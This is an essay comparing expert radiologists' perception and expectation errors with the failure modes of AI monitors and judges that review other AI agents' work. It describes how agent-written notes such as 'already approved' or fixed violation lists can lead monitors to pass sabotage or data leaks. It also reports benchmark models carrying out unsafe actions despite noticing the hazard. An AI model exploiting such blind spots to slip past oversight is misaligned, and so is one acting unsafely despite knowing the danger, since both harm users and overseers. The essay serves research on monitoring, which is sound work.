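# What human expert errors of expectation and perception suggest about AI overseers

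## Errors of seeing and errors of expecting

Expert observers sometimes miss things that are in plain view. Radiologists overlook tumours, pilots misread instruments, and scientists explain away results that later prove important. Researchers have studied such errors since the 1940s, and their findings are relevant to AI companies' use of AI models to review the work of other AI models. It is an open question how far the reviewing models fail in the ways people do. An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another AI system's outputs or actions and judges whether they are correct or safe. People often call it an AI judge when it grades answers and an AI reviewer when it checks code.

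Two examples from radiology show the difference between errors of seeing and errors of expecting. A phone call interrupts a radiologist halfway through reading a CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices through the body. The radiologist forgets where they stopped and never looks at the slices that contain the abnormality. Another radiologist sees the abnormality but already has a diagnosis in mind, and takes the finding as confirmation although it points to a different one. *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes both kinds of mistake.

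The interrupted radiologist made a perceptual error, a miss in which the reviewer never took in the relevant signal. The radiologist with the ready-made diagnosis made an expectation error, a miss or false alarm caused by what the reviewer assumed beforehand. A single miss can be both, because "perceptual" describes where the process failed and "expectation" describes why. Expectations affect where people look, what they recognise and what they conclude. A radiologist who expects trouble in the lungs may never look at the shoulder at the edge of the film, and so never see the fracture there.

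### How radiologists became the test case

*Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) begins its history of the subject with mass screening for tuberculosis. In the 1940s the US Veterans Administration had a vast and growing stock of chest X-rays and wanted to know which type of film revealed the most cases. A team compared several types and reported in 1947 that none did better than the others, but the five readers disagreed to a surprising degree. That study and a 1949 follow-up by the San Francisco radiologist Henry Garland showed that readers disagreed with one another in about 30 percent of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20 percent.

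Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands replicated the work. In south Wales, readers disagreed about which coal miners' films showed lung disease serious enough for compensation. As Lysen points out, researchers at the time focused on radiologists because they were easier to study than other doctors, not because they were thought to be worse. An X-ray film stays the same, so a researcher can give it to ten readers, or to one reader twice, which isn't possible with a physical examination.

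*A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020) gives Garland's error rate as 33 percent on films that contained an abnormality. In ordinary practice, where many films are normal, the rate is about 4 percent. Rates from academic settings range from 13 to 90 percent depending on the type of image, the set-up and what counts as an error, so an error rate is hard to interpret without those details. Still, Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State, told RSNA that the rate is the same as in 1949, despite the introduction of CT and MRI. He takes this as a sign that the cause lies in people rather than their equipment.

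### Where a miss happens

When readers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show how the error happened. Asking the readers is of limited help. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their marks were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked.

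Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the eye movements instead. In their 1978 study, clinicians searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancer, while a device tracked their gaze. The researchers then took the nodules that the clinicians had failed to report and sorted them by what the eyes had done:

- In a search error, the gaze never landed on the nodule.
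- In a recognition error, the gaze landed there briefly and moved on, with no sign that the reader had noticed anything.
- In a decision error, the gaze stayed on the nodule or kept coming back, and the reader still reported nothing. Presumably the reader had noticed the spot and judged it harmless.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the rules for classifying misses. A miss was a search error if the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is a little more than a thumb's width at arm's length. If the gaze did come that close, the miss was a recognition error when the look lasted less than 600 milliseconds and a decision error when it lasted longer. About 30 percent of the misses were search errors, 25 percent were recognition errors and 45 percent were decision errors, so the eyes had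 been on the nodule in about 70 percent of the misses.

Later work on other parts of the body found broadly similar proportions. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, says the three types of error are roughly equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. He suspects CT is changing this. A stack of slices makes a finding less ambiguous, which should reduce decision errors, but also gives the reader far more to look through.

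The method's weak point is inferring recognition from gaze time. Mello-Thoms and colleagues later set the cut-off at 1,000 milliseconds, so a look of 800 milliseconds is a decision error under Kundel's rule and a recognition error under theirs, even though the reader's mental process is the same. Brunyé and colleagues add that people also look longer at things they cannot make out, so a long look may reflect uncertainty rather than recognition. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a 2021 review of research on lung cancer detection, found the longest gaze times on spots that readers wrongly called nodules, which fits that concern.

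Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, object to any single cut-off because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. They describe how Berbaum and colleagues tried to avoid using one by having radiologists describe their search aloud while reading chest X-rays. The share of decision errors fell, and more of the misses looked like failures of recognition. But talking aloud also reduced the number of misses, so the method changed what it was supposed to measure.

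Even "never looked" is an estimate, because people take in something from the area around the point of gaze. Wu and Wolfe report that researchers have struggled to determine how far this area extends. One study of lung nodules put its useful radius at 3.5 degrees, while another found that detection had dropped by half at 5 degrees. The 2021 review also found that misses with no gaze on the nodule were rare, which is hard to reconcile with Kundel's 30 percent. The general finding that many misses happen after the eyes have reached the target holds up best. The exact split between recognition and decision errors depends heavily on the cut-off and the type of image.

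Waite and colleagues note that clinicians call every overlooked abnormality a "perceptual" error. On that usage, perceptual errors make up 42 to 80 percent of all errors of interpretation. But by the gaze measure, about 40 percent of these omissions are decision errors, in which the clinician looked at the spot for some time. Under the narrower definition given above, search errors and most recognition errors are perceptual, but most decision errors are not. An expectation can cause any of these three types of error.

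### Sensitivity and criterion

A reader can avoid every miss by flagging every film, so counting misses alone says little about skill. Psychologists separate two quantities. Suppose a reader gives each film a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and reports every film above some cut-off. Sensitivity is how well the scores tell faulty cases from sound ones. If diseased films mostly score in the 80s and healthy films in the 20s, sensitivity is high. If both kinds score around 50, it is low, and no choice of cut-off will help much. The criterion is the cut-off itself, meaning how much evidence the reader demands before flagging a case. A lower criterion brings fewer misses and more false alarms. (Doctors also use "sensitivity" for the plain share of diseased cases that a reader catches, a number that mixes the two quantities.)

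Radiologists had this idea early. Lysen recounts that researchers in Garland's day wondered whether an "optimistic" or "pessimistic" outlook affected a reader's results. This is a question about the reader's criterion. Around 1960 the radiologist Lee Lusted, who had volunteered as a film reader in one of Garland's studies, described an experimental film scanner for which researchers could choose an "operating point" between too many misses and too many false alarms.

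The distinction matters because a change in either quantity can increase misses. Adamo and colleagues report both patterns among radiologists who missed one abnormality on a film that also showed another. In some studies, the radiologists caught fewer abnormalities while their false alarms stayed level, so they had become worse at telling sick from healthy. In others, detections and false alarms fell together, so they had become more reluctant to report anything. Lowering the cut-off for reporting can restore a reluctant radiologist's earlier performance, but a radiologist who has become worse at telling the films apart can recover the lost detections only by raising more false alarms than before.

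### When an expectation becomes an error

Relying on expectations is usually right. Wu and Wolfe use the example of looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen. Someone who knows the kitchen does not search the floor, because the grinder is almost never there. They will miss it on the rare day when it is, but skipping the floor is still a sensible policy. Expert radiologists likewise look at less of an image than beginners do. In one study of lung scans, radiologists searched an average of 26 percent of the lung tissue, but that part contained 75 percent of the nodules.

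When evidence is uncertain, a good judgment combines what the reader knew beforehand with what the image shows, because both carry information. If a shadow could be either of two diseases and one is much more common in patients of that age, the more common disease is the better guess. Readers can legitimately form expectations from the base rate, which is the share of all reviewed cases that contain the fault. A miss caused by such an expectation is still an expectation error, but preventing every such miss may do more harm than good.

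The reasoning itself goes wrong when the expectation is false, as when a request form names the wrong knee, or when the same expectation is counted twice. Suppose a referral letter justifiably raises the odds of pneumonia over cancer from even to three to one, and the shadow on the film fits both diseases equally well. The odds should stay at three to one. A radiologist who sees the shadow as typical pneumonia because of the letter, and then gives the letter its full weight again, arrives at nine to one with no new evidence. Two people can make this mistake together if the doctor who wrote the letter reads the radiologist's report as independent confirmation.

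The most serious failure occurs when an expectation replaces the evidence, so that the person reading the film would have written the same report whatever it showed. Anchoring, the habit of looking for support for a preconceived idea despite opposing information, can cause this failure. Brunyé and colleagues note that a diagnostician may hold a hypothesis before seeing the image. That is harmless as long as the image can still overturn the hypothesis.

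### What an AI monitor does

A language model continues a text one small piece at a time, and each new piece depends on everything before it. To use the model as a monitor, an engineer writes an input that ends where the verdict should begin.

The monitor's input begins with instructions. *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 paper on detecting sabotage, includes a typical set. The monitor there watches an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through tools such as email, files and banking. It must judge whether the agent has gone beyond the user's task or against the user's wishes, for instance by moving money or weakening protections. The material under review follows the instructions. In this paper, it consists of the user's task and a transcript of the agent's work, with its messages, the tools it called and what those tools returned. Some monitors also have their own tools and can open a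 file or run a test instead of relying on the transcript. The monitor then reasons in writing and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The people who run the system choose a cut-off, and a score above it can stop the agent or bring in a human.

OpenAI already works this way. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company disclosed in March 2026 that it monitors its internal coding agents with a system built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. After each session ends, the monitor reads the agent's tool use and internal reasoning and passes suspicious cases to people.

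A monitor has no eye movements to help classify its misses. A model that is given a transcript receives all of it, so the closest thing to a search error is missing something that never reached the model, such as a file the monitor did not open or lines cut off by a length limit. For other misses, the monitor's written reasoning is a rough guide. The miss resembles a recognition error if the monitor never mentions the suspicious step, and a decision error if it mentions the step but excuses it. This guide has much the same weakness as gaze time, because the written reasoning may leave out some of what affected the monitor's score.

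Expectations can enter this process at four points. The earliest is training, when the model learns which patterns usually accompany problems. A model trained mostly on sound, tidy code may treat tidiness as a sign of soundness, much as a radiologist's past cases shape what looks normal to them.

A monitor's instructions can also create expectations. The instructions in *Telling FIBS* include the sentence "Legitimate exploration and reading are expected". *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (also October 2026) used the small model GPT-5-nano as a monitor that scored agents from 0 to 10, and its instructions include the line "Sometimes benign actions look suspicious." Both sentences are reasonable, since a monitor without them might flag every file an agent opens, but they also set in advance how the monitor should interpret ambiguous evidence. Only a comparison with and without such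 a sentence can show whether it reduces detections.

Notes from other people or models can also shape what an overseer expects. The material under review may include a code comment, an earlier reviewer's approval, or the agent's own report that all tests passed. These work like the referral letter, except that the system under review may have written them.

The last entry point is the monitor's own earlier output. Once a monitor has written that a session looks routine, that sentence becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterwards, including the score. If a monitor reviews a long session in stages and sees its previous verdicts, an early mistake can affect its verdicts on much later stages.

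### Testing for an expectation error

Suppose a monitor passes a faulty transcript that carries the note "already approved". The note may have misled the monitor, or the monitor may have been unable to spot the fault in the first place. Telling these apart takes three findings, and the test is the same for a radiologist, an airline crew and a language model:

1. The error occurs: the reviewer misses the fault, or raises a false alarm, in the situation of interest.
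2. An availability check succeeds: under other instructions, the same reviewer can report the signal.
3. Changing the expectation, with the material left alone, changes the error.

Some human misses fail the availability check. Waite and colleagues show a knee X-ray of a 17-year-old with a small dent in the thigh bone, a sign of a torn ligament. Several radiologists missed the dent even though they had unlimited time and knew the film was abnormal. Spotting it depends on knowing the sign, so they probably lacked that knowledge rather than being misled by an expectation. By contrast, most radiologists in one well-known study overlooked a gorilla in a lung scan, although the gorilla was easy to see under control conditions.

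An AI model needs more than one correct answer to pass. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin on which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Testing for reliability requires repeated trials. A direct question is also a strong hint, because a monitor asked whether the agent moved money knows what to look for. A pass therefore shows that the monitor could read the signal, but does not show whether it would have found the signal without help.

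Testing the third finding requires sound cases as well as faulty ones. If removing a reassuring note makes the monitor flag more cases of both kinds, the note had raised the monitor's criterion for flagging. If the monitor flags more faulty cases but no more sound ones, the note had lowered the monitor's sensitivity. Experimenters can also add a misleading cue and count harmful flips, which are correct verdicts that become wrong. Because a model's verdicts can vary from run to run, experimenters should compare this count with the number of verdicts that flip when they rerun the same cases unchanged.

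When a person and a model both meet the test, they make the same error under similar conditions, but the causes can differ. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with a student who does well by cheating without knowing the subject and another who knows it but panics and does badly.

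Firestone is mainly concerned with differences between humans and machines that look deeper than they are. Image classifiers of the 2010s such as AlexNet, which had to pick from a fixed list of labels, would label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". This seemed very unlike what a person would do, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices matched the machine's more often than chance.

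Oversight raises the opposite problem, in which people and models behave similarly for different reasons. Human sight is sharp only in a small central area, whereas an image model may receive the whole picture at the same resolution. A radiologist can miss something because they were looking elsewhere or because their working memory was full. A language model might miss the same thing after reading a reassuring note because such notes were nearly always true in its training text.

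*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring human tendencies from a model's output too easily, and equally against dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a human way. Unequal test conditions make both mistakes easier. Human participants often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get the task without preparation, and a model may fail only because it did not answer in the required format.

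The cause of an error matters because many safeguards target it. Bettina Siewert, a Boston radiologist interviewed by RSNA, recommends limiting interruptions in the reading room. That helps a person who might otherwise lose their place in a scan, but it would do little for a model that receives the whole transcript at once.

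## Radiologists who missed a gorilla in a lung scan

In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a video of a ball game and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walked among the players and beat their chest. About half of the viewers did not notice. This is the best-known case of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while paying attention to something else.

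*The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) repeated this kind of test with experts. It tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists as they searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla on five of its slices. The gorilla was about the size of a matchbook, 48 times as large as an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83 percent) did not report it, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

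In the terms of the eye-tracking research, at most eight of these misses were search errors. The other twelve were probably recognition errors rather than decision errors, since a radiologist who recognised a gorilla in a patient's lung would likely have mentioned it.

### A breast cancer on a lung scan

Radiologists never need to find gorillas, so their experience might still protect them from missing real disease. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training. They had to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest CT scans. The last scan came from a real patient and also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, which was visible on 17 of the 66 slices.

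Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the final scan had shown signs of breast cancer or swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists (66 percent) had missed the mass, and 15 (30 percent) had missed the nodes. The true figure for the mass may be higher, because three of the 17 who said they had seen signs of breast cancer also answered no to at least one broader question, such as whether they had noticed any other medical findings.

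As the availability check, a second group of 30 radiologists saw the same scan with a list of possible abnormalities to tick. Only one missed the mass, and three missed the nodes. Nobody ticked either on a normal scan, so they were not just ticking everything. The list was a strong hint. This group also worked online on their own screens, but the share who missed the mass fell from 66 to 3 percent, which is too large a drop for a difference in screens to explain.

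Experience made no measurable difference to whether radiologists noticed the mass. Those who missed it had 12.1 years of experience on average, and those who saw it had 12.8. Chest specialists and the radiologists who found the most nodules did no better than the others. This seems to conflict with the gorilla study, in which untrained people missed the gorilla more often than radiologists did. Williams and colleagues suggest that searching for nodules is harder for beginners, which leaves them less attention for anything else.

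Evidence from other fields is mixed, and experience may help in some tasks. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated traffic stop in which 58 percent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33 percent of experienced officers. Williams and colleagues used only one critical scan, too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience in radiology, but their result makes it hard to argue that expertise reliably prevents such misses.

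### What the task makes relevant

Psychologists explain such misses by attentional set, which is what a task has prepared the observer to treat as relevant. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, people who tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. When they tracked the white shapes instead, the pattern reversed. Wolfe points out that the radiologists in the gorilla study were looking for small, round, white spots, and the gorilla was large, irregular and black.

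Location seems to matter too. More radiologists missed the breast mass than the lymph nodes, although the mass was far bigger than any nodule. Williams and colleagues suspect this is because the lymph nodes lay inside the chest wall, while the mass lay outside it, where a person searching for lung nodules has no reason to look.

People may take in more of a missed object than they can report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) found that observers who had apparently failed to notice an object were still somewhat sensitive to its features. "Blindness" may therefore be too strong a word, because failing to see and failing to report are less clearly distinct in people than it suggests.

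The breast mass was an incidental finding, a possibly important abnormality that is not what the reader is mainly searching for. A radiologist who checks a scan for pneumonia should also report a lung tumour. Wu and Wolfe note that radiologists learn search strategies for such findings. The duty to report them has drawbacks, because most turn out to be harmless. *How did I miss that?* (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017) cites a review that found incidental findings in 24 percent of cases. It also cites a study of 5,800 head scans in which doctors followed up on about 3 percent, mostly without any direct consequence for the patient.

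Missing an incidental finding differs from missing a nodule during a nodule search, because the radiologist has only a loose idea of what to look for. It also differs from missing a gorilla, because a radiologist knows that a scan might show an unrelated cancer but wouldn't think of a gorilla. Hults and colleagues therefore count a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected and irrelevant to the task. They reviewed 14 papers on medical settings and concluded that most did not clearly show inattentional blindness rather than another kind of miss. Even the missed breast mass is arguable by this definition, since radiologists know that other diseases can turn up.

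Misses can also be common without inattentional blindness. In a laboratory version of the problem, Wolfe and colleagues had 12 volunteers search displays of photographs for three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and for items from three broad categories, such as furniture. The volunteers knew that both kinds were targets, and both appeared equally often. They missed 9 percent of the specific objects and 27 percent of the items from the broad categories. In a second experiment, where only a fifth of the targets came from the broad categories, the miss rates were 5 and 37.5 percent. The researchers' explanation is that people learn when to stop searching partly from the easy targets, and so stop too early for the hard ones.

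### Narrow tasks for AI models

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for a similar effect in AI models. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of scans by combining eight lung nodules with eight dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung under pressure or free air below the diaphragm. In June 2026, four models received each description with three different instructions:

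- "provide a detailed work-up of the nodule"
- "report only the nodule; do not mention anything else"
- "report all clinically significant findings"

Two AI judges then decided whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding, and Shin counted a mention only if both agreed. The measure of the effect is the gap between the open instruction, which asks for everything, and a narrow one:

gap = *R*(open) − *R*(task)

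*R* is 1 if the answer mentions the dangerous finding and 0 otherwise. Shin averages the gap only over the descriptions for which *R*(open) is 1. This builds the availability check into the measure, because a finding the model cannot report even when asked for everything does not count as an omission.

With the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding in about 100 percent of cases. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the finding in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models reported the finding in any case.

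When Shin repeated the work-up test, 91 percent of the models' answers contained the requested assessment of the nodule. The models would have scored well on a benchmark that graded only that assessment, even though GPT-4o left out a life-threatening finding in four out of five cases.

The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the four models had to report on the vehicle ahead while something else, such as a child entering the road, posed a danger. They mentioned the danger in 58 to 97 percent of cases when the instruction was narrow but did not forbid other remarks. Shin attributes the weaker effect to the hazards being more striking.

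Shin also ran an image version of the gorilla experiment. A yellow star or a faint disc lay over the lungs in 48 pictures, and the models had to either count pairs of ribs or describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial. GPT-4o mentioned the star in 96 percent of its descriptions and in none of its rib counts. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 88 percent of descriptions and 54 percent of counts. GPT-4o's 96 percent probably overstates how often it detected the star, because it also reported an artificial object in 36 percent of descriptions of pictures that had none.

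Three larger models took a shortened version of the text test with 24 scenarios. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent. One of its answers called it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". In a further test, Shin told Opus 4.8 that any mention of another finding would count as a failure, and it still reported the dangerous finding in 96 percent of cases. Shin suggests that developers differ in how they weigh obedience against safety reporting during training, but did not have the training data to test this.

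These results have several weaknesses. Most of the models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025), and the one model that largely escaped the effect was among the newest in the study. GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing, so its result for the detailed work-up rests on nine scenarios. The 64 descriptions are combinations of a few templates, and when Shin allowed for this, the plausible range for GPT-4o's 8 percent result ran from 0 to 23 percent. The image set contained duplicates, an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment, but leaving these out barely changed the results.

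The AI judges also read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could have missed a warning near the end. When judges read the complete answers three weeks later, the two OpenAI models' warning rates under the work-up instruction rose to 19 and 20 percent. The omission in these older models is real and still large at those rates, but its exact size is uncertain because the first count found only about half as many warnings.

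### Is the model just obeying?

A model told to look only at nodules may leave out other findings because it is doing what the user asked. This is largely true of the instruction to report only the nodule, which forbids mentioning anything else. The request for a detailed work-up has no such restriction, so its results are more informative, though a model could still reasonably take it as a limit on what the user wants to read.

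Shin replies that instructions produce the human effect too. Viewers miss the gorilla because someone has asked them to count passes. Similarly, 11 of 12 eye doctors missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal fragment when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. On this view, obedience and inattentional blindness are compatible explanations, because following the instruction narrows the observer's attention.

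The reply establishes that people and models share a trigger, but not that the same process follows. When asked directly, people who miss the gorilla say they did not see it, and Hults and colleagues require a direct measure like this before calling a miss inattentional blindness. A model that leaves out a collapsed lung may have failed to register it, or may have registered it and left it out as irrelevant to the request. Asking the model afterwards would not show which happened, because it would have access to the whole description again when it answered.

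Newer models sometimes register a danger and follow the instruction anyway. *SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark, gave models unsafe instructions in chat and in a robot simulator. Models flagged the hazard first in 73 percent of the episodes in which they went ahead with something unsafe. Before pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid in the simulator, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that the mixture would give off chlorine gas and planned to mention this in its report. Claude Fable 5.2 went ahead without first pointing out the danger in only one episode. Unlike Shin's models, these models did mention the danger, so the two failures are not the same. But the result shows that a model's unsafe behaviour is poor evidence that it overlooked the danger. In the simulator, 32 percent of the unsafe episodes contained no visible mention of the hazard, and in those the model may have either missed the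 danger or noticed it and gone ahead anyway.

Another of Shin's experiments suggests that the models' omissions don't come from a human-like shortage of attention. People miss more unexpected things when their main task is harder. Shin asked the models one, two or three questions about the nodule. With one question, they almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three, Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 88 percent of cases, while the OpenAI models still never did. The average answer grew from 189 characters with one question to 1,046 with three. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the workload. This fits a model that limits what it reports better than one that runs out of attention.

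If that is right, the problem should be easier to fix in models than in people. When asked for all significant findings, Shin's models reported nearly everything they had omitted. A general warning helps people less. Simons found in 2010 that viewers who already knew about the gorilla video were no better at noticing a different unexpected event.

### Monitors with a fixed list of violations

A developer might tell a monitor to check an agent's transcript for three violations: moving money, deleting files and switching off security software. If the agent instead emails customer records to an outsider, the monitor can correctly find none of the three violations and pass the transcript. If its only output is a suspicion score for the listed violations, it has nowhere to report the leak, even if the leak appears in its reasoning.

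Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested a closely related case in October 2026. Three AI judges, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, graded reports on security weaknesses in 12 invented company cloud systems. Each judge could see the full inventory of each system and worked through a list of yes-or-no checks. A report passed only if every answer was yes. For each system, one report left out a real weakness that whoever wrote the checks had not known about.

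The judges caught none of these 12 omissions when they used a hand-written list of six checks per system. They caught 92 to 100 percent with another list that included the open question "does the report mention every other real weakness in the inventory?" The researchers then asked models to improve that second list. Sonnet kept the open question but rewrote it as a list of the weaknesses it expected, and the catch rate fell to 25 percent. Opus deleted the question for nearly every system and called it vague in one note.

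Dropping the list did not solve the problem either. When the judges gave only an overall verdict, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a known weakness, and Opus passed 75 percent of them. Explicitly asking the judges to look for anything else that was there helped, and in this experiment the open question never caused a correct report to fail. Similarly, a second model with open instructions recovered the findings omitted from Shin's scan descriptions.

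Writing a longer list helps only so much, because important items can be lost when the list is shortened. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6 Sol draft grading criteria for four legal review tasks and compared them with criteria from senior experts. The full pool of drafts covered 88 percent of the experts' criteria, but coverage fell to 35 percent when an automatic ranking picked the top 60, about the length of the experts' own lists. The ranking favoured points that came up repeatedly in the drafts, so it could easily drop a rare but important one.

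Pairing an open question with a list of specific violations resembles the task Wolfe and colleagues gave their volunteers, who did markedly worse on the broad categories than on the specific objects. The Claude judges did not show that weakness, but they had only 12 omissions to find and an inventory to check against. A monitor reading a long agent transcript usually has no inventory. Developers would have to measure whether an open question works as well there, using violations that are not on the list. In the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, the judges still caught all 60 planted flaws after the open question was removed, so a test on known violations alone would have shown no change.

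## Second lesions missed after a first is found

The radiologists who overlooked the breast mass were searching for something else, but radiologists also miss abnormalities of the kind they are looking for when they have just found another one. In 1962, the radiologist William Tuddenham suggested that a first find leaves radiologists satisfied with the image, so they stop looking too soon. This drop in detection after a first find became known as satisfaction of search. Psychologists often call it "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. According to the 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, such misses make up as much as a third of reading errors in some kinds of radiology.

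### The same abnormality, alone and in company

To test whether finding one abnormality makes readers miss another, researchers need to compare how often readers detect the same abnormality with and without the other present. A high miss rate on films with two abnormalities isn't enough evidence, because the missed one may be faint and readers might have missed it on its own too.

Around 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested whether radiologists are more likely to miss one abnormality when another is present. In one experiment, they took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and added an artificial nodule, which was easier to see, to half of them. Radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the nodule was there. They are able to detect such abnormalities, and do so fairly often when nothing else is on the film.

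### Why a first find might hide a second

If Tuddenham was right that readers stop searching once they find something, they should spend less time on films with two abnormalities, because they find one sooner. In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues found no such difference. In 1998 they tracked eye movements and found that radiologists looked at the real abnormality for just as long whether or not the film also contained a nodule. Students searching for the letter T among Ls also missed second targets after finding a first, and they searched about as long with two targets as with one. A 1995 study found shorter reading times for films with two abnormalities, but it allowed only 30 seconds per film, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80 percent of trials.

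Many researchers concluded that early stopping was at most a minor cause, and turned to two other explanations. One is perceptual set, the idea that finding a target makes people look for more targets like it. In a simulated baggage search with close to 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. But finding the first target still caused some misses even when the second was identical, so perceptual set cannot be the only cause.

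The other explanation is that the first target uses up attention and working memory that the searcher needs for the second. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first one vanished after they found it. In another, the search ended at the first find, and the same display came back a little later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start. Distractors crowded around a second target also led to more misses, though they had no such effect around a lone target.

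Adamo and colleagues combine these findings in their attentional template theory. They propose that the target just found stays in working memory as the pattern to look for, which takes up capacity and biases the search towards things that look similar.

### Early stopping reconsidered

In *Satisfaction of search* (August 2026), Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues revived the idea that readers stop searching early after a first find. They argue that total reading time includes the time spent examining and reporting that find, which can hide a shorter search afterwards. For example, a 2013 study of CT scans by Berbaum's group found that when a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on all the others, so their total time barely changed.

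In the new experiment, 60 people with no radiological training searched photographs of dense forest for half-transparent faces. Each of 36 scenes came in three otherwise identical versions, with an easy face, a faint face or both, and each participant saw only one version of each scene. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene. The researchers subtracted the time participants took to answer questions about each face they clicked on.

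Participants found the faint face 58.3 percent of the time when it was alone and 48.1 percent when the scene also contained an easy face. They also gave up sooner after a find, searching for an average of 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face but missed the faint one, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a lone faint face. Participants who tended to keep searching after a find showed a smaller drop in detection, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

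Hollingworth and colleagues also checked for a trap in the statistics. Suppose a researcher counts only the scenes in which a participant found the easy face first. This leaves out the scenes in which the faint face came first, which are the ones where it was easiest to spot. Detection of the faint face would seem to drop even if the easy face had no effect on it. A formula from Becker and colleagues gives the rate to expect from this selection alone:

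expected rate = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the detection rate for a lone faint face (0.583), and *q* is the share of scenes in which the easy face was found first, among those where both were found (about 0.88). The expected rate is about 55 percent. The actual rate was 46 percent, so a drop of about nine points remained.

Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment. They found 68.5 percent of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50 percent of those that appeared with an easy face. They also stopped searching about 10 seconds sooner after finding the easy face. But the researchers had calculated that they needed 40 participants, and the images showed forests rather than X-rays.

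The experiment is good evidence that people stop sooner after a find, but stopping sooner is not necessarily a mistake. Each untrained participant saw 60 pictures. Of the 36 with an easy face, 12 also had a faint one. Of the 24 without an easy face, 12 had a faint one. So the chance of a faint face was one in three after an easy find and one in two when nothing had turned up. Participants did not know these proportions, but with limited time it made sense to move on sooner after a find. Expectations seem to matter, since Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first.

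### Does experience help?

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) compared 34 people who had experience with breast images and 42 students. Both groups searched computer-generated mammograms for up to two lesions, either masses or calcifications (specks of calcium). Every image with two lesions had matching versions with only one of them.

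On average, the participants found 52.2 percent of lesions that appeared alone and 29.6 percent of the same lesions after finding another. The experienced group was faster but did no better overall, and its drop was just as large.

Experience changed which second lesions people found. The students found 36.7 percent of second lesions when they were the same type as the first, but only 18.9 percent when they were the other type. The experienced group found just under 30 percent in both cases. This suggests that training may weaken perceptual set without removing the larger tendency to miss a second lesion after finding a first.

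However, the test gave the experienced readers little chance to use their skills. All masses were identical, as were all calcifications, and nobody could zoom in or adjust the contrast. Both groups also had false-positive rates above 50 percent. Experience may still help with real mammograms.

### Code files with up to nine faults

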